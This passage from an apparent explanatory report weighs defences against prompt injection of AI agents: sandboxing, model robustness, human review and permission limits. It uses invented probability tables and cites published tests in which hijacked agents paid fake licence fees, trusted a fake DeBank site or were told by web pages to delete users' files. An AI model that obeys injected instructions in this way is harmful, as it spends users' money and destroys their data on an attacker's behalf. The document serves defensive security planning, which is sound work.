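| False content from an injection | Partly reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Partly reduces |
| Slant learned in training | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Partly reduces |

The first row shows the risk that sandboxes mainly address, for comparison. Robustness never rates higher than "partly reduces" because persistent attackers have beaten even well-trained models. Human review gets no higher a rating because most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. The time review takes also varies between rows. Approving a payment takes seconds, but checking a research summary for slant can take as long as doing the research.

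A good rating for permissions also assumes that the agent can do its job under tight limits. An assistant that must answer strangers using confidential files needs access to both untrusted mail and private data, so a rating of "reduces" would be too optimistic for it.

### Does isolation make up for an easily hijacked model?

It can, but only if the isolation is strict enough to outweigh the difference between the models. A rough way to compare two set-ups is to multiply two probabilities:

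chance that the attack succeeds = chance of hijacking × chance that a hijacked agent can reach the attacker's goal

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Set-up | Chance of hijacking | Chance that the goal is reachable | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily hijacked model, strict limits | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Resistant model, loose limits | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Resistant model, strict limits | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

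With loose limits, the easily hijacked model would have a 25% chance of causing the harm (50% × 50%), so strict limits cut its risk tenfold. Even with strict limits, it is riskier than the resistant model with loose limits, because the resistant model is 25 times harder to hijack. If the strict limits left only 1% of goals within reach, the easily hijacked model's risk would fall to 0.5%, and it would be the safer of the two. Isolation makes up for a model being easier to hijack only when it cuts the chance of reaching the goal by a larger factor than the gap in hijacking rates.

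The calculation is too optimistic when attackers know what the agent can do. Suppose an attacker might want any of 20 things, and strict limits leave only one of them possible. An attacker who picks a goal at random has a 5% chance of choosing that one, but an attacker who knows the product will choose it every time, which raises the second probability from 5% to 100%. The attack then succeeds 50% of the time against the easily hijacked model and 2% of the time against the resistant one, and isolation does not lower the chance of that particular harm.

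Attackers can often work out what an agent is able to do. Anyone can guess that a shopping agent can buy things, and some of the successful injections in Wang and colleagues' shopping tests exploited this. Other attacks aren't tailored to each agent's limits, such as a web page with instructions for every visiting agent to delete the user's files. The simple multiplication describes that kind of attack fairly well.

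The calculation also covers only one attempt, and the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts. If the sandbox still allows what an attacker wants to do, a resistant model therefore doesn't prevent it for long unless someone notices the failed attempts.

Isolation remains useful because what an attacker can still achieve may be worth much less to them. A 50% hijacking rate may be tolerable if the worst a hijacked agent can do is spoil a draft, but 2% is far too high if it can empty a bank account. Before choosing a model, a company should list what a hijacked agent could still do and estimate how much harm the worst of those actions would cause.

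### Restrict certain models or contain them all?

A company or government worried about hijacked agents could ban the models that are easiest to hijack or require strict limits around every model.

The case for restricting which models may be used is strongest where the agent needs the same access that an attacker would use. If an assistant must read strangers' mail and reply without supervision, the model's own resistance is one of the few defences left, and models differ widely in resistance, as they did in Anthropic's comparison of replayed attacks. Switching models may also be easier than redesigning a product. If the problem is a slant learned in training, switching models is the only one of these measures that removes the cause.

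It is hard to decide which models to forbid. A company that used Zscaler's payment test to ban the four models that paid the fake licence fee would still have allowed the two that trusted the fake DeBank site in Zscaler's other test. Rankings in larger comparisons also change when testers move the injection or use a different task. A ban based on country would be even cruder, since attackers found some American models in the Arena about as easy to hijack as the Chinese ones. Any list also needs updating whenever a developer releases a new version.

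Containment limits damage without anyone having to predict which model will fail, so it covers untested models, unseen attacks, and malicious packages that run without the model's involvement. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google's security team that injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". If he is right, a company that relies on choosing a good model will eventually need a way to limit the damage. In the Cline case, a bot that could only read and label reports would have been much safer with any model.

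A sandbox's protection depends on its settings, and people loosen them when they interfere with work. Sandboxing also does little to stop injected instructions from corrupting an agent's work or making it give false answers. A company might even take more risks because its agents are sandboxed, for example by choosing a cheaper model or connecting more accounts.

No published test has compared the two policies directly. Zscaler's payment test comes closest, but Zscaler deliberately removed spending limits, so the test measured only the effect of changing the model. A spending limit of zero should have stopped all four payments without changing the model, but it wouldn't have helped an agent whose job was to buy software licences.

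The sensible policy therefore depends on the agent's job. A coding agent that works on a disposable copy of a project, with no keys and no network, can run on a fairly weak model if someone reviews its code before using it. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices has to read text from outsiders and move money, so it needs a cap on payments, a list of approved suppliers, and a model that has done well in adaptive tests of that kind of work.
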